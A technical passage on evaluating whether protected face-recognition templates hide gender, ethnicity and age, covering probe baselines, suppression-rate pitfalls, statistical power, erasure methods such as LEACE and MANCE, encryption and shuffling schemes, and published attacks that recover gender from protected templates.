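The same probes should also run on the unprotected latent, to check that they can detect the attribute when it is certainly there. The TEMPER probes scored 96.0% for gender and 90.0% for ethnicity on this check, so bad probes or labels can't explain a score near chance on a protected template.

A study that reports plain accuracy should also give the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always guessing the largest group. Öztürk and colleagues collected published results for the Deep Variational Privacy Funnel, the method that releases random samples. At one setting, a support vector machine predicted gender from its latents with 84.8% accuracy on Morph, a face dataset, and 63.7% on FairFace. By their calculation, about 84.6% of the Morph images belong to one gender, so always guessing that gender would have been almost as accurate on Morph. The higher accuracy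 there therefore doesn't show that the latents reveal more about gender.

That doesn't show that the Morph latents were blind. A classifier could reach the same plain accuracy of 84.8% by getting about 91% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group right, and its balanced accuracy would be 71%.

The third comparison is with a latent shortened without using attribute labels. Many methods for hiding an attribute also shorten the latent, and a shorter latent holds less information about everything. The tester can keep as many leading principal components of the unprotected latent as the protected one has numbers, then run the same probes. Öztürk and colleagues' probes predicted gender with 70.7% balanced accuracy from 42 components, and with 54.5% from a 42-number TEMPER template that had almost the same true match rate. Shortening alone therefore accounts for about 25 points of the 41.5-point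 drop from the unprotected score, and training with gender labels accounts for the other 16.

### Suppression rate and privacy gain

Many papers condense the result into a suppression rate,

SR = (A_o − A_p) / A_o,

where A_o is the accuracy on the original latents and A_p the accuracy on the protected ones. Others report the privacy gain, (1 − A_p) − (1 − A_o), which is simply A_o − A_p. Kaushik and colleagues report both, and give 1 as the ideal privacy gain.

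A gain of 1 would require A_o to be 100% and A_p to be 0%. But a probe with 0% accuracy on gender would reveal everyone's gender, since an attacker could reverse its answers. If the scores are balanced accuracies, a perfectly blind latent lowers gender accuracy from 96.0% to 50%, a suppression rate of 0.48, and ethnicity accuracy from 90.0% to 25%, a rate of 0.72. Gender would appear less well hidden than ethnicity, although both were hidden perfectly.

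The suppression rate is even less reliable when it is calculated from plain accuracy on groups of unequal size. For example, 59.82% of the images in CelebSet are in the 23–40 age band. Kaushik and colleagues protected ArcFace latents by compressing them and then encrypting them in a form that still allows computation. As an alternative, they tried adding random noise.

| CelebSet latents | Age accuracy | Suppression rate | AUROC |
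|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 87.68% | – | 0.88 |
| With random noise | 59.23% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Compressed and encrypted | 6.12% | 0.93 | 0.46 |

The AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance, indicates that the classifier failed in both cases, even though the suppression rate makes encryption look almost three times as effective as noise. With noise, the classifier's accuracy was close to what it would get by always answering 23–40, but it did far worse with encryption, probably because it put nearly every face in one of the small bands, such as 3–22, which holds 7.28% of the images. That difference comes from the classifier's default answer, not from how much age information the latents hold. If it had always answered 23–40, the encrypted latents would have had a suppression rate of 0.32 too. Kaushik and colleagues concede that imbalance in their datasets may explain some of their nearly ideal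 privacy gains.

The choice of classifier can also inflate the suppression rate. Terhörst and colleagues report that Negative Face Recognition suppressed attributes by up to 36%. That figure is for age on Adience, a dataset of everyday photographs, with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees). For a support vector machine, which was more accurate before protection, the rate was only 14%. These rates imply that the random forest was right about 34% of the time on the protected templates and the support vector machine about 52%, so an attacker would use the support vector machine. It is safer to report the best probe's balanced accuracy before and after protection, along with the chance level.

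### How small a leak the test can detect

Suppose a latent is perfectly blind to gender, and the tester has one latent for each of n people, half of them women. A probe can only guess, but it will rarely score exactly 50%, just as 1,000 coin tosses rarely give exactly 500 heads. If it guesses "woman" half the time, its balanced accuracy will typically differ from 50% by about 50/√n percentage points (the standard error). That is 1.6 points for 1,000 people and 0.8 points for the 3,531 people in IJB-C.

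A common rule is to count a score as evidence of leakage if guessing would exceed it only one time in 40. The table lists this cut-off and the true accuracy a probe needs to pass it four times in five.

| People tested | Standard error | Cut-off | Accuracy detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 59.8% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 53.1% | 54.4% |
| 3,531 | 0.8 points | 51.6% | 52.4% |
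| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51.0% | 51.4% |

A probe with a true accuracy of 52% would pass the cut-off about 24% of the time with 1,000 people, and about 66% of the time with 3,531. Unequal groups make the test weaker. With w women and m men, the standard error is 25 × √(1/w + 1/m) percentage points, which is 2.6 points for 100 women and 900 men, compared with 1.6 for 500 of each.

A leak that is small on average could still be serious for some people. If a latent revealed the gender of one person in twenty with certainty and nothing about the rest, a probe would score 52.5%, which Öztürk and colleagues would count as near chance. It would help to check whether the probe is much more accurate on its most confident predictions.

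These calculations assume one latent per person. Adding photographs of the same people helps much less than adding people, because a recognition encoder gives all of one person's photographs similar latents. If a probe misclassifies a woman as a man in one picture, it will probably do so in the next. The 33,584 pictures from IJB-C would give a standard error of 0.27 points if they were all independent, and 0.84 if the probe classified all of each person's pictures correctly or all incorrectly. If the correlation between its results on two pictures of one person were 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.6. The gap is larger for CelebSet, which has 72,489 images of 80 people. The standard error is 0.2 points if the images are treated as independent, and 5.6 if each person is treated as one observation.

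The bootstrap gives a confidence interval even if the tester doesn't know how strongly pictures of the same person are correlated. The tester draws people at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many people as the test set, includes all of each person's pictures, and recomputes the score. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval. Öztürk and colleagues did this for their true match rates. Drawing individual pictures instead of people would make the interval too narrow.

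Reporting the best of several probes also biases the result upward, because each probe's score on a blind latent varies around 50% by chance and the highest is usually above it. The protocol produces nine scores per encoder, one for each of three probes and six for nearest neighbours. Two of the nine are always equal, since correcting for group size can't change the vote of a single neighbour. With 1,000 people, the best of eight independent probes that guess at random would score 52.3% on average and exceed 52.5% more than a third of the time. With 3,527 people, it would average 51.2% and exceed 52.5% about 1% of the time. Real probes tend to make the same mistakes, so the true effect is smaller. Öztürk and colleagues still measured 50.5% on templates that had lost almost all information about the face. This bias is one reason they set their cut-offs 2.5 points above chance.

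They also measured the bias directly, with a permutation test. They kept the probes' predictions fixed, shuffled the true labels among the test people while keeping one label for all pictures of the same person, and recomputed the best score. They did this 1,000 times for each of 179 encoder settings with low leakage. For each setting, they took as the limit the score that only one shuffle in 40 exceeded. The limits were between 50.0% and 51.4% for gender and between 25.4% and 25.7% for ethnicity. Only four TEMPER encoders had real scores at or below their limit. Several others counted as near chance, at up to 52.5% for gender, even though the test had detected some leakage. Alternatively, choosing the best probe on one group of people and reporting its score on another removes the bias but leaves a smaller test set.

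### Control tasks

A large probe can memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily it does so. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's representation of the word. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. Since these labels follow no pattern, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its label.

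A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task but 71.2% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the neural network and 26.0 for the linear probe.

As a control, the tester can give each person a random gender label, attach it to all of that person's photographs and train the probe again. If nobody appears in both the training and test sets, the probe should score about 50%, because remembering the training people's labels doesn't help it guess other people's random labels. A score clearly above 50% suggests that some people are in both sets, perhaps under different names. If a tenth of the test people were also in the training set and the probe remembered all their labels, it would score about 55%.

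Age allows a second control because it differs between photographs of the same person. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, groups a model's internal states by their position in a chain of reasoning and shuffles the real labels within each position. The equivalent for faces is to shuffle each person's ages among their own photographs before training. A probe trained on the shuffled ages can learn roughly how old a person is across all their photographs, but not which photographs were taken later. If a probe trained on the real ages predicts age better, the latent also records changes in a person's age between photographs.

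A probe with low selectivity can still reveal a real leak. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe itself. That assumption is clearly false for face templates, because they are meant to identify people, which makes random labels attached to known people easy to learn.

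Hewitt and Liang favour restricted probes, such as networks with only 10 hidden units, because they want to know whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has simply learned the task. That distinction doesn't matter to an attacker. If a large network can predict the gender of people it has never seen, the latent leaks gender, even if the same network is good at memorising. A tester should therefore use control tasks to check the split, but shouldn't subtract the control score from the leakage or drop a strong probe because its selectivity is low.

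## Why a probe at chance does not show that the attribute is gone

A probe at chance shows only that one type of classifier, trained in one way on one set of data, did not find a usable pattern. The latent is blind to gender only if every possible classifier fails, so no number of failed probes can establish blindness. A single probe that predicts gender well above chance, for people outside its training data, proves that the latent leaks gender, even if every other probe fails.

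Even a large neural network can miss what a simpler method picks up. While working out which parts of TEMPER mattered, Öztürk and colleagues trained a version with a nonlinear encoder. On its templates, logistic regression predicted gender with 50.8% balanced accuracy, and their standard neural network scored 50.0%. A tester with only these two probes would have called the templates blind. But a nearest-neighbours probe scored 64.3%. (The templates were useless anyway, with a true match rate of 0.4%.)

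### A training adversary at chance

When an encoder is trained to defeat a classifier, that classifier's failure is the weakest evidence that the encoder is blind to the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this with tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the encoded tweet. Half the tweets had each race label, so chance was 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, so the encoder appeared to have removed race completely.

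They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. It scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. A new classifier also outperformed the adversary when they changed the encoder's task and when they tried to hide gender or age. In one of these tests, adversarial training lowered a new classifier's accuracy on gender only from 60.1% to 58.5%, although the adversary's accuracy was close to 50%.

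The two classifiers had the same architecture, so the adversary can't have failed because it was too small. More likely, it failed because the latents kept changing while it trained. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the encoder flips the signs whenever the adversary has learned the rule. The adversary will be right about half the time on average. But whenever training stops, the coordinate still separates the sexes perfectly, and a new classifier can learn the current rule now that the signs no longer flip.

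Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units (the new classifier kept 300), increased the weight of its term in the training loss, and used several adversaries at once. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely.

A variant of TEMPER produced a larger gap on faces. Its encoder outputs an average latent and a spread for each face. During training, the privacy penalty applied to a random sample drawn around the average, but the stored template is the average, rescaled to unit length. Öztürk and colleagues trained this variant with privacy weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The training adversary never scored above 51.8% on gender, while a new neural network always scored at least 62.2%.

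In this variant, the encoder can make the sample less informative about gender without changing the stored templates. It can shrink all the averages towards zero until they are small compared with the noise, and rescaling to unit length then undoes the shrinking. The noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.135 in each coordinate. If a coordinate's average is 0.01 for women and −0.01 for men, the best guess from a noisy sample is right only 53% of the time, but the average reveals the gender every time. The comparison is less clean than the one with tweets, because the new network was also larger than the adversary and standardised its inputs.

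Training harder against an adversary can even make an attribute easier to predict. TEMPER normally starts from the leading principal components. When Öztürk and colleagues started it from random weights, a heavier privacy penalty increased the leakage. The table gives the best probe's balanced accuracy on gender for templates of 42 numbers.

| Privacy weight | Starting from principal components | Starting from random weights |
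|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.5% | 54.6% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 58.8% |
| 30 | 51.7% | 65.8% |

Logistic regression scored 49.5% at predicting gender from the same templates on which another classifier scored 65.8%. The remaining gender information was therefore in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

### Traces that a linear probe cannot use

Suppose a latent consists of a single number z. For both women and men, z follows a bell curve centred on 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for women and 2 for men. A value of z far from 0, in either direction, is evidence that the face is a man's.

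Logistic regression, fitted to plenty of data with equal numbers of women and men, will give even odds for every face. A positive weight on z would correctly favour "man" for large positive values, but it would also confidently favour "woman" for large negative values, where most faces are men's too. The errors on the negative side would increase the training loss more than the correct predictions on the positive side reduced it. A negative weight has the same problem in reverse, so the best weight is zero.

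| Rule | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted logistic regression | Same answer for everyone | Same answer for everyone | 50% |
| "Man" if z is above 1.36 | 91.3% | 24.8% | 58.1% |
| "Man" if z is above 1.36 or below −1.36 | 82.6% | 49.7% | 66.1% |

The second rule is the best that uses a single threshold, and the third is the best possible rule. The cut-off of 1.36 is where the two bell curves cross. The log of the odds that a face is a man's is 0.375z² − 0.693, so a logistic regression given z² as an extra input would find the best rule easily. A tester can likewise give a linear probe the squares and products of all the coordinates, but a 512-number template has 131,328 of them.

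An accuracy of 66.1% is modest, but several traces of this kind can together reveal the attribute much more accurately. If a latent had ten independent coordinates like z, the best rule would add up their squares and be right 93% of the time, while a fitted linear probe would still score 50%.

LEACE is designed to make the group means equal, and it leaves other differences alone. Öztürk and colleagues' neural network could therefore still predict gender from the erased templates with 96.0% balanced accuracy, while logistic regression was at chance. When they kept only the templates' leading principal components, applying LEACE afterwards changed the neural network's accuracy by no more than a percentage point. They also ran INLP, which removes one linear direction after another, for up to 20 rounds, and the best probe never fell below 92%.

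The same gap appears for many other facial attributes. For each of 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, He and colleagues used LEACE to erase one attribute from the latents of four general-purpose image networks, not from recognition templates. They kept all of each person's photographs on the same side of every split. The table gives the AUROC for the erased attribute, averaged over the pairs.

| Probe | AUROC after LEACE |
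|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the images used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The 0.5 in the first row does not show how well the erasure worked. LEACE equalises the group means on the images used to fit it, so a linear probe fitted to those same images gives every face the same score. AUROC counts ties as half, so the result is exactly 0.5. This would happen for any attribute and any image network, however much the latents still revealed. He et al. still describe fitting a probe this way as a common check on erased latents.

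The second row is slightly above chance because LEACE estimates the means from a limited sample, and new people's means differ a little. The remaining squared gap is proportional to the number of coordinates and inversely proportional to the number of images used to fit LEACE. Fitting LEACE on more images would bring the linear probe closer to 0.5 but would not change the third row.

### How researchers tested the nonlinear erasers of 2026

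Newer methods also try to erase nonlinear traces. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) train a small neural network to predict the attribute, then nudge each latent in the direction that weakens the prediction. To protect other information, they nudge it only along directions in which similar, unaltered latents vary. After every eight rounds, they train a new network from scratch, since the old one may no longer detect traces that another could use. Their strongest version first applies LEACE and a step that reduces differences between groups in how the latent coordinates vary together.

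They tested the method on all 40 CelebA attributes, using latents from CLIP, one of the four networks in the LEACE experiment above. The method had to remove each attribute without lowering accuracy on five other attributes by more than 3 points on average. It stayed within that limit for all 40 attributes when the other five were the least correlated with the target, and for 34 when they were the most correlated. Accuracy on the erased attribute was then close to chance on average. Obliviator, the leading earlier method, stayed within the limit for 29 and 15 attributes, respectively.

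These results show that MANCE does better than its rivals on one test, but the test is not very demanding. For each attribute, Avitan and colleagues trained a network with 128 hidden units on 1,200 images and tested it on 300, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 points. They also scored each step of the erasure on the test images and reported the allowed step whose score was closest to chance, which makes the leakage look smaller than it is.

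Their leakage score is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. It can miss serious leaks when an attribute is rare. Suppose 5% of people have an attribute, and the latent representation identifies a group in which 40% have it. This leak is large, but "no" is still the more likely answer for everyone, so the most accurate classifier always predicts "no" and gets a leakage score of zero.

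Avitan and colleagues found that LEACE and two other high-coverage methods left only 4 to 7 points of leakage on CelebA. Yet on latents erased with LEACE, He and colleagues' neural networks could rank a random positive image above a random negative one at least 86% of the time (an AUROC of at least 0.86). These networks were trained on roughly 23,000 images, about twenty times as many as Avitan and colleagues used. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two measures are on different scales and the studies used CLIP slightly differently. Still, a leakage score near zero on the first test doesn't rule out a high AUROC on the second. Avitan and colleagues also say that their measurements do not guarantee that the attribute is unrecoverable.

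*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tests its eraser only on representations of text. The paper trains new classifiers on the erased representations of short biographies to predict each person's profession and gender. On one language model's representations, the gender classifier was right about 56% of the time, which the paper treats as roughly chance, and the profession classifier about 74% of the time. With Obliviator, another erasure method, profession accuracy was only 56% to 61% at a similar level of gender leakage. The paper also uses a statistical test of independence, so it does not rely on classifiers alone. These results do not show how well the method would work on face templates, which have to distinguish thousands of people.

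FaRM, a nonlinear eraser designed for text, from 2022, spreads out the latents within each group and uses no adversary. Öztürk and colleagues ran it on ArcFace templates and tested the result with all four of their types of probe. At the longest training time, the best probe scored 51.0% on gender, and the true match rate was 66.8%. For ethnicity, none of the 15 settings brought the best probe down to 27.5%, the level they count as near chance. They also cite an earlier kernel-based eraser that protected against one nonlinear adversary but not others, so an eraser that withstands four types of probe may still fail against a fifth.

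### Unsuitable inputs and training data

A probe of the right type can still fail because of how the tester prepares its inputs. In the previous section, for example, the simpler neural network scored 50.0% on templates where one with better-prepared inputs scored 70.4%. Those templates came from the TEMPER variant with the noise loophole. They shared a large offset, so they all pointed in nearly the same direction, and the differences between women and men were tiny compared with the values themselves.

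The simpler network's accuracy on its training data would have revealed the problem. It was 58.6%, exactly the share of men in the training pictures, so the network had learned nothing. A large network can usually memorise some of the people it trains on, as long as the templates still distinguish them. If a probe cannot beat the majority rate even in training, the tester should suspect the probe before concluding that the encoder removed the attribute.

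Some probes fail more obviously. The support vector machine did not converge on one set of PFRNet templates, so Öztürk and colleagues measured the leakage there with the other three types of probe. If they had used only the support vector machine, they would have had no result for those templates.

A probe's result depends on its training data even when training goes well. The main TEMPER results come from probes trained on VGGFace2 and tested on other datasets. To see whether this understated the leakage, Öztürk and colleagues split each test set into two halves with no people in common, trained new probes on one half and tested them on the other. For gender, the leakage of one TEMPER setting rose from 51.7% to 53.6%, just above the 52.5% they treat as near chance. Another setting, with 22-number templates, stayed below that level.

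Ethnicity was less well hidden. Probe accuracy rose above the near-chance level of 27.5% for every TEMPER setting they tested, reaching 28.7% and 30.0% for the two with the lowest leakage. For a setting chosen to preserve more recognition accuracy, probe accuracy rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, more than double the chance level of 25%. This setting seemed to offer the best recognition accuracy at its level of leakage with the original probes, but with the new ones it leaked more than the versions of PE-MIU, FaRM and Multi-IVE it had beaten. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that TEMPER's near-chance result for ethnicity holds only for probes trained on VGGFace2.

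The new probes did this with about 19,000 pictures, half of RFW, whereas the VGGFace2 probes had 3.1 million. TEMPER had learned to hide ethnicity as it appears in VGGFace2, so the traces that probes could learn from the same pictures may have been exactly the ones it had removed. RFW also has about the same number of pictures of each group, unlike VGGFace2.

An attacker could do the same with a stolen database if it included people whose ethnicity was public. An encoding should therefore be called blind only if a probe stays at chance when trained on latents from the population where the system will operate, not just on a convenient public dataset.

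### Attributes that are hidden but still present

Every practical probe can fail on an encrypted latent even though all the information remains. Kaushik and colleagues used fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compare two encrypted latents without decrypting them. Anyone can encrypt a latent with the public key, but decrypting it requires a private key that the server doesn't have. The encrypted numbers look like noise to a classifier without that key, and its AUROC in their age test was no better than chance.

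Encrypting a latent does not make it blind if blindness means independence from the attribute. The encrypted latent and the public key together determine the original, up to small rounding errors, and so they determine whatever the original reveals about gender or age. An attacker without the private key would need an enormous amount of computation to work it out. A probe at chance does not show what an attacker could learn if that key leaked.

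Kaushik and colleagues added a second layer, PolyProtect, in case the encryption key leaks. It combines the latent's numbers using polynomials that differ between users, and is meant to stop an attacker from recovering the original latent. However, they found that PolyProtect without encryption still reveals age, gender and ethnicity, so an attacker with the key could still infer those attributes. They also cite earlier research showing that homomorphic encryption can leak attributes even without a stolen key, if the system computes statistics such as means and variances.

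PE-MIU hides information more simply, by shuffling the blocks of numbers in each template into a new random order. It realigns the blocks whenever the system compares two templates. An ordinary probe does badly because it relies on each coordinate meaning the same thing in every template.

An attacker who doesn't know the order of the blocks can still use a classifier that treats the template as an unordered collection. Such a classifier can use any pattern that survives shuffling. The toy encoder B from the first section has such a pattern, because its two numbers are equal for a woman and unequal for a man, whichever order they are in. Öztürk and colleagues included classifiers of this type in their tests of PE-MIU.

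They could also recover the order of larger blocks, as described earlier. A template split into blocks of 32 numbers has 16 blocks, which can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders. Because the order could be recovered despite this, the number of possible orders is a poor measure of protection.

With smaller blocks, PE-MIU's gender leakage fell to near chance, but its true match rate was 64.7%, compared with 97.6% for unaltered templates. The system also has to line up the blocks and presumably makes more mistakes when they are small, which would explain the drop in recognition. These templates still contain every number in the original, so their low leakage score depends on nobody finding a better way to restore the order, or to use the templates without restoring it. Since the system has to be able to compare shuffled templates, an attacker may be able to do so as well.

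### Repeated releases of a noisy latent

Methods that add random noise can pass a probe test on one latent per photograph but fail when an attacker collects several latents of the same photograph. In the earlier example, a coordinate is 1 for women and −1 for men, with noise of standard deviation 10. If the system draws new noise for each latent it releases, the attacker can average the latents, which divides the noise's standard deviation by the square root of their number.

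| Releases averaged | Standard deviation of the remaining noise | Best accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54% |
| 25 | 2 | 69% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 98% |

A system might release this many latents if it encodes a face at every login, or if it lets users submit the same photograph repeatedly. Drawing the noise once and storing the result avoids the problem until the person enrols again.

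Very strong noise makes averaging impractical, but it also hides the face. Kaushik and colleagues tested a standard form of privacy noise and found that it hid the attributes best when the privacy budget was at most 0.1, but that this protection made face recognition worse. At a budget of 0.1, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 28, while a typical coordinate of a 512-number latent of unit length is about 0.04. An attacker would need to average about 400,000 releases to make the noise as small as a typical coordinate, although a probe that combined many coordinates could work with fewer.

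Repeated releases can reveal an attribute even if a single one is perfectly blind, so averaging does not explain every such leak. Suppose the latent is a single 0 or 1. Each time it encodes a photograph of a woman, the encoder outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. For half the photographs of men it always outputs 0, and for the other half it always outputs 1. A single latent is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 for both sexes, so it is exactly independent of gender and no classifier can beat 50%.

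Two releases from the same photograph of a man always match, but two from the same photograph of a woman match only half the time. An attacker who guesses "man" whenever two releases match is right for all the men and half the women, a balanced accuracy of 75%. With ten releases, guessing "man" only if all ten match raises the balanced accuracy to 99.9%.

An encoder without randomness can have the same weakness if an attacker obtains latents from several photographs of one person. Testing one latent at a time can miss this, so the tester has to decide what an attacker could realistically collect and give the probe all of it as a single input.

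### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

Probes can also mislead in the other direction, since a high score need not mean that the latent encodes the attribute itself. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) distinguish features that change when the attribute changes from features that are only correlated with it in the data. They prove that a probe may use the correlated features even when those features don't improve its accuracy.

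Suppose a latent has two coordinates, one that depends on gender and one that depends on hair length, with positive numbers for long hair.

| Face | Gender coordinate | Hair coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Man 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Man 2 | −3 | 1 |

The gender coordinate alone classifies all four faces correctly, and the closest faces are a distance of 1 from the boundary. Many linear classifiers end up with the boundary that keeps the closest faces as far away as possible, including logistic regression if it is trained for long enough on data that a line can separate. Here that boundary gives both coordinates equal weight, which increases the distance to 1.41 because the two hardest cases, Woman 1 and Man 1, have the hair length that the probe associates with their gender. Kumar and colleagues show that agreement among such borderline cases is enough to make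 the probe use the irrelevant feature.

The error matters most when someone uses the probe to remove the attribute. INLP would delete the diagonal direction that this probe uses. Woman 1 and Man 1 would then be at the same point, but Woman 2 and Man 2 would still be far apart, and the hair information would be mixed with the remaining gender information. Another round of INLP would delete the only direction left.

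A probe that relies on a correlated feature can still be a valid measure of leakage. If the latent records hair length and hair length predicts gender in some population, then the latent leaks gender in that population, and an attacker can use it. But the probe's score may not apply to other sets of images. Avitan and colleagues report a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.80 between the CelebA labels for being male and wearing lipstick. A gender probe trained on CelebA could therefore do well mainly by detecting lipstick, and its score would be a poor guide to leakage from passport photographs of people without make-up.

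Labels can create a similar problem. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with tweets, other researchers had predicted the race labels from each writer's location and choice of words. A classifier that recovers those labels from an encoded tweet may be detecting the same word choices, and it could be wrong about people whose writing doesn't fit the labelling method's assumptions. The comparison between the adversary and the new classifier still holds, because both were trained to predict the same labels. But it is less certain what the new classifier's extra accuracy reveals about the writers' actual race.

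Testing a probe on a second dataset guards against this, since a quirk of one collection is unlikely to help on another. But it also makes real leakage easier to miss, as TEMPER's ethnicity results suggest. The rise from 36.2% to 53.4% could mean that probes trained on VGGFace2 failed to detect traces of ethnicity. It could also come partly from peculiarities of RFW, such as the sources of its pictures or how its creators assigned people to the four groups. Öztürk and colleagues labelled VGGFace2 themselves but used RFW's own labels, so the two sets of probes were not trained on quite the same categories. Running the RFW-trained probes on a third dataset would help separate these explanations. Either way, the higher figure is the relevant one for the people in RFW, because it measures how well an attacker could predict their labels.

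## What a latent that still identifies people must reveal

A latent that identifies everyone perfectly also reveals their gender, however the encoder was trained, because anyone who can tell whose latent it is can look up that person's gender.

Datasets normally give each person one gender label, so the attribute C is a function of the person Y. If the latent Z determines the person, then Y is a function of Z, and so is C. The uncertainty about the attribute that remains after seeing the latent, H(C | Z), is then zero. For a blind latent, it would equal H(C), the uncertainty before seeing the latent, which is one bit if women and men are equally common. Öztürk and colleagues conclude from this argument that removing an attribute reduces recognition accuracy.

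To exploit this, an attacker needs a labelled photograph of the same person, encoded the same way as the stolen template. If the system's true match rate is 82%, the two will match 82% of the time, even if every probe performs at chance. But this attacker already knew the person's gender, and has mainly learned whose template it is. Hiding attributes can't prevent that, because the templates exist to match photographs of the same person.

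A latent that still identifies people can only protect those whose labels the attacker doesn't have. In principle, that protection could be complete. Suppose a government assigns passport numbers at random. The number identifies its holder, and the passport register gives the holder's gender, so H(C | Z) is zero. But someone who knows the genders behind a million numbers still can't tell the gender behind another one. Leakage tests therefore use people who weren't in the probe's training data.

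The argument is weaker for age, because one person's age differs between photographs. A latent that determines the person can be independent of age only if everyone in the collection appears at the same mix of ages. In real collections, some people appear only as children and others only as pensioners, so recognising the person narrows down the age.

### An encoding that is exactly blind

A latent can be exactly blind and still hold a lot of information about a face. One way to achieve this is to replace each measurement with its rank within the person's own group. Take the face widths of four women and four men:

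| Rank within group | Woman's face width | Man's face width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 mm | 128 mm |
| 2 | 126 mm | 134 mm |
| 3 | 130 mm | 139 mm |
| 4 | 137 mm | 145 mm |

The width itself leaks gender, since guessing "man" above 132 mm is right for six of the eight people. The rank does not, because each rank occurs equally often among women and men. For a continuous measurement v, the encoder would output

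z = F_c(v),

where F_c(v) is the share of group c whose value is below v. In every group, z is then spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A decoder can recover the original value from the rank and the group together. It returns 130 mm for rank 3 and "woman", and 139 mm for rank 3 and "man". This suits editing, where the user sets the attribute separately.

The encoder's output doesn't distinguish a woman from a man of the same rank. Each of the eight widths identifies one person, but a rank only narrows the choice to two. Any blind latent loses identity information in this way. A person's identity determines the attribute, so the remaining uncertainty about the person, H(Y | Z), is at least H(C | Z). For a blind latent, H(C | Z) equals H(C), which is one bit for two equally common genders or two bits for four equally common ethnic groups.

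This is a small loss, given that picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits. In a town of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, an encoder could pair each woman with one man and give both the same latent in every photograph. Two different people chosen at random would share a latent with probability 1 in 1,999. The system would therefore have a true match rate of 100% at a false match rate below 1 in 1,000, even though its latents revealed nothing about gender. So the identity argument shows that a gender-blind latent can't identify people perfectly, but it can't explain losses as large as those researchers have measured.

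Nobody knows how to build such an encoder for real faces. Even the ranking method is hard to apply, because the encoder needs a person's group to compute their rank. If it relies on a gender classifier that misclassifies a woman as a man in one photograph, she gets a different rank in that photograph, and the system may fail to recognise her.

Ranking each number of a latent separately is not enough either, because the relation between two numbers can still reveal gender, as in encoder B from the first section. To remove such relations, the encoder would have to rank the second number only among people in the same group who share the first number, the third only among those who share the first two, and so on. It would soon have too few people to compare. Even if each number were only "high" or "low", 20 numbers would give more than a million combinations, and VGGFace2's 3.1 million labelled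 pictures would average about three per combination.

### Recovering gender from similar strangers

A face encoder has to give similar latents to two photographs of someone it has never seen, so it must rely on what the face looks like, and people who look alike often share a gender. In *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues used this correlation to infer gender without any photograph of the target.

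Recognition systems tend to give higher similarity scores to two strangers of the same gender or race than to two strangers who differ, an effect called broad homogeneity. The effect is strongest among the highest scores. To keep recognising people, a protected system has to preserve most high scores, including some between strangers who look alike. Osorio-Roig and colleagues therefore expected the effect to persist after protection. An exactly blind latent would not show it, because scores between strangers would have the same distribution whether or not they shared a gender.

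The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker collects photographs of about equally many women and men and runs them through the protection method. The attacker doesn't need to know how the method works.
2. The attacker compares the stolen template with each of the new ones, using the system's own comparison.
3. The attacker averages the ten highest scores for women and the ten highest for men, and guesses the gender with the higher average.

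They also tried other numbers of scores, weighted averages and majority votes. Their two targets were PFRNet, which splits the template into an identity code and an attribute code, and PE-MIU, which shuffles blocks of numbers. *PE-MIU*, the 2020 paper that introduced shuffling, reports much stronger suppression than earlier work and recognition close to the unmodified system's.

| Method | Gender accuracy its designers reported | Attack using the most similar stranger | Attack using ten scores |
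|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | 50–59% | 74.9% | 79.5% |
| PE-MIU | 45–52% | 85.2% | 88.7% |

The attack figures are averages over pairs of datasets, one for the attacker and one for the targets. The best single result was 94.4%, against PE-MIU. Osorio-Roig and colleagues left out pairs where they found the same people in both datasets, so the attack did not depend on recognising the target. The figures in the last column may be slightly too high because they use whichever scoring rule worked best on the test data, but the column for the most similar stranger involves no such choice.

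Using PE-MIU's own comparison made gender much easier to predict, because the comparison realigns the shuffled blocks. With LFW photographs as the attacker's collection and Adience templates as the targets, an ordinary nearest-neighbours classifier predicted gender with 58.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 86.5% when the attacker used PE-MIU's comparison to find the most similar person in LFW and guessed that person's gender.

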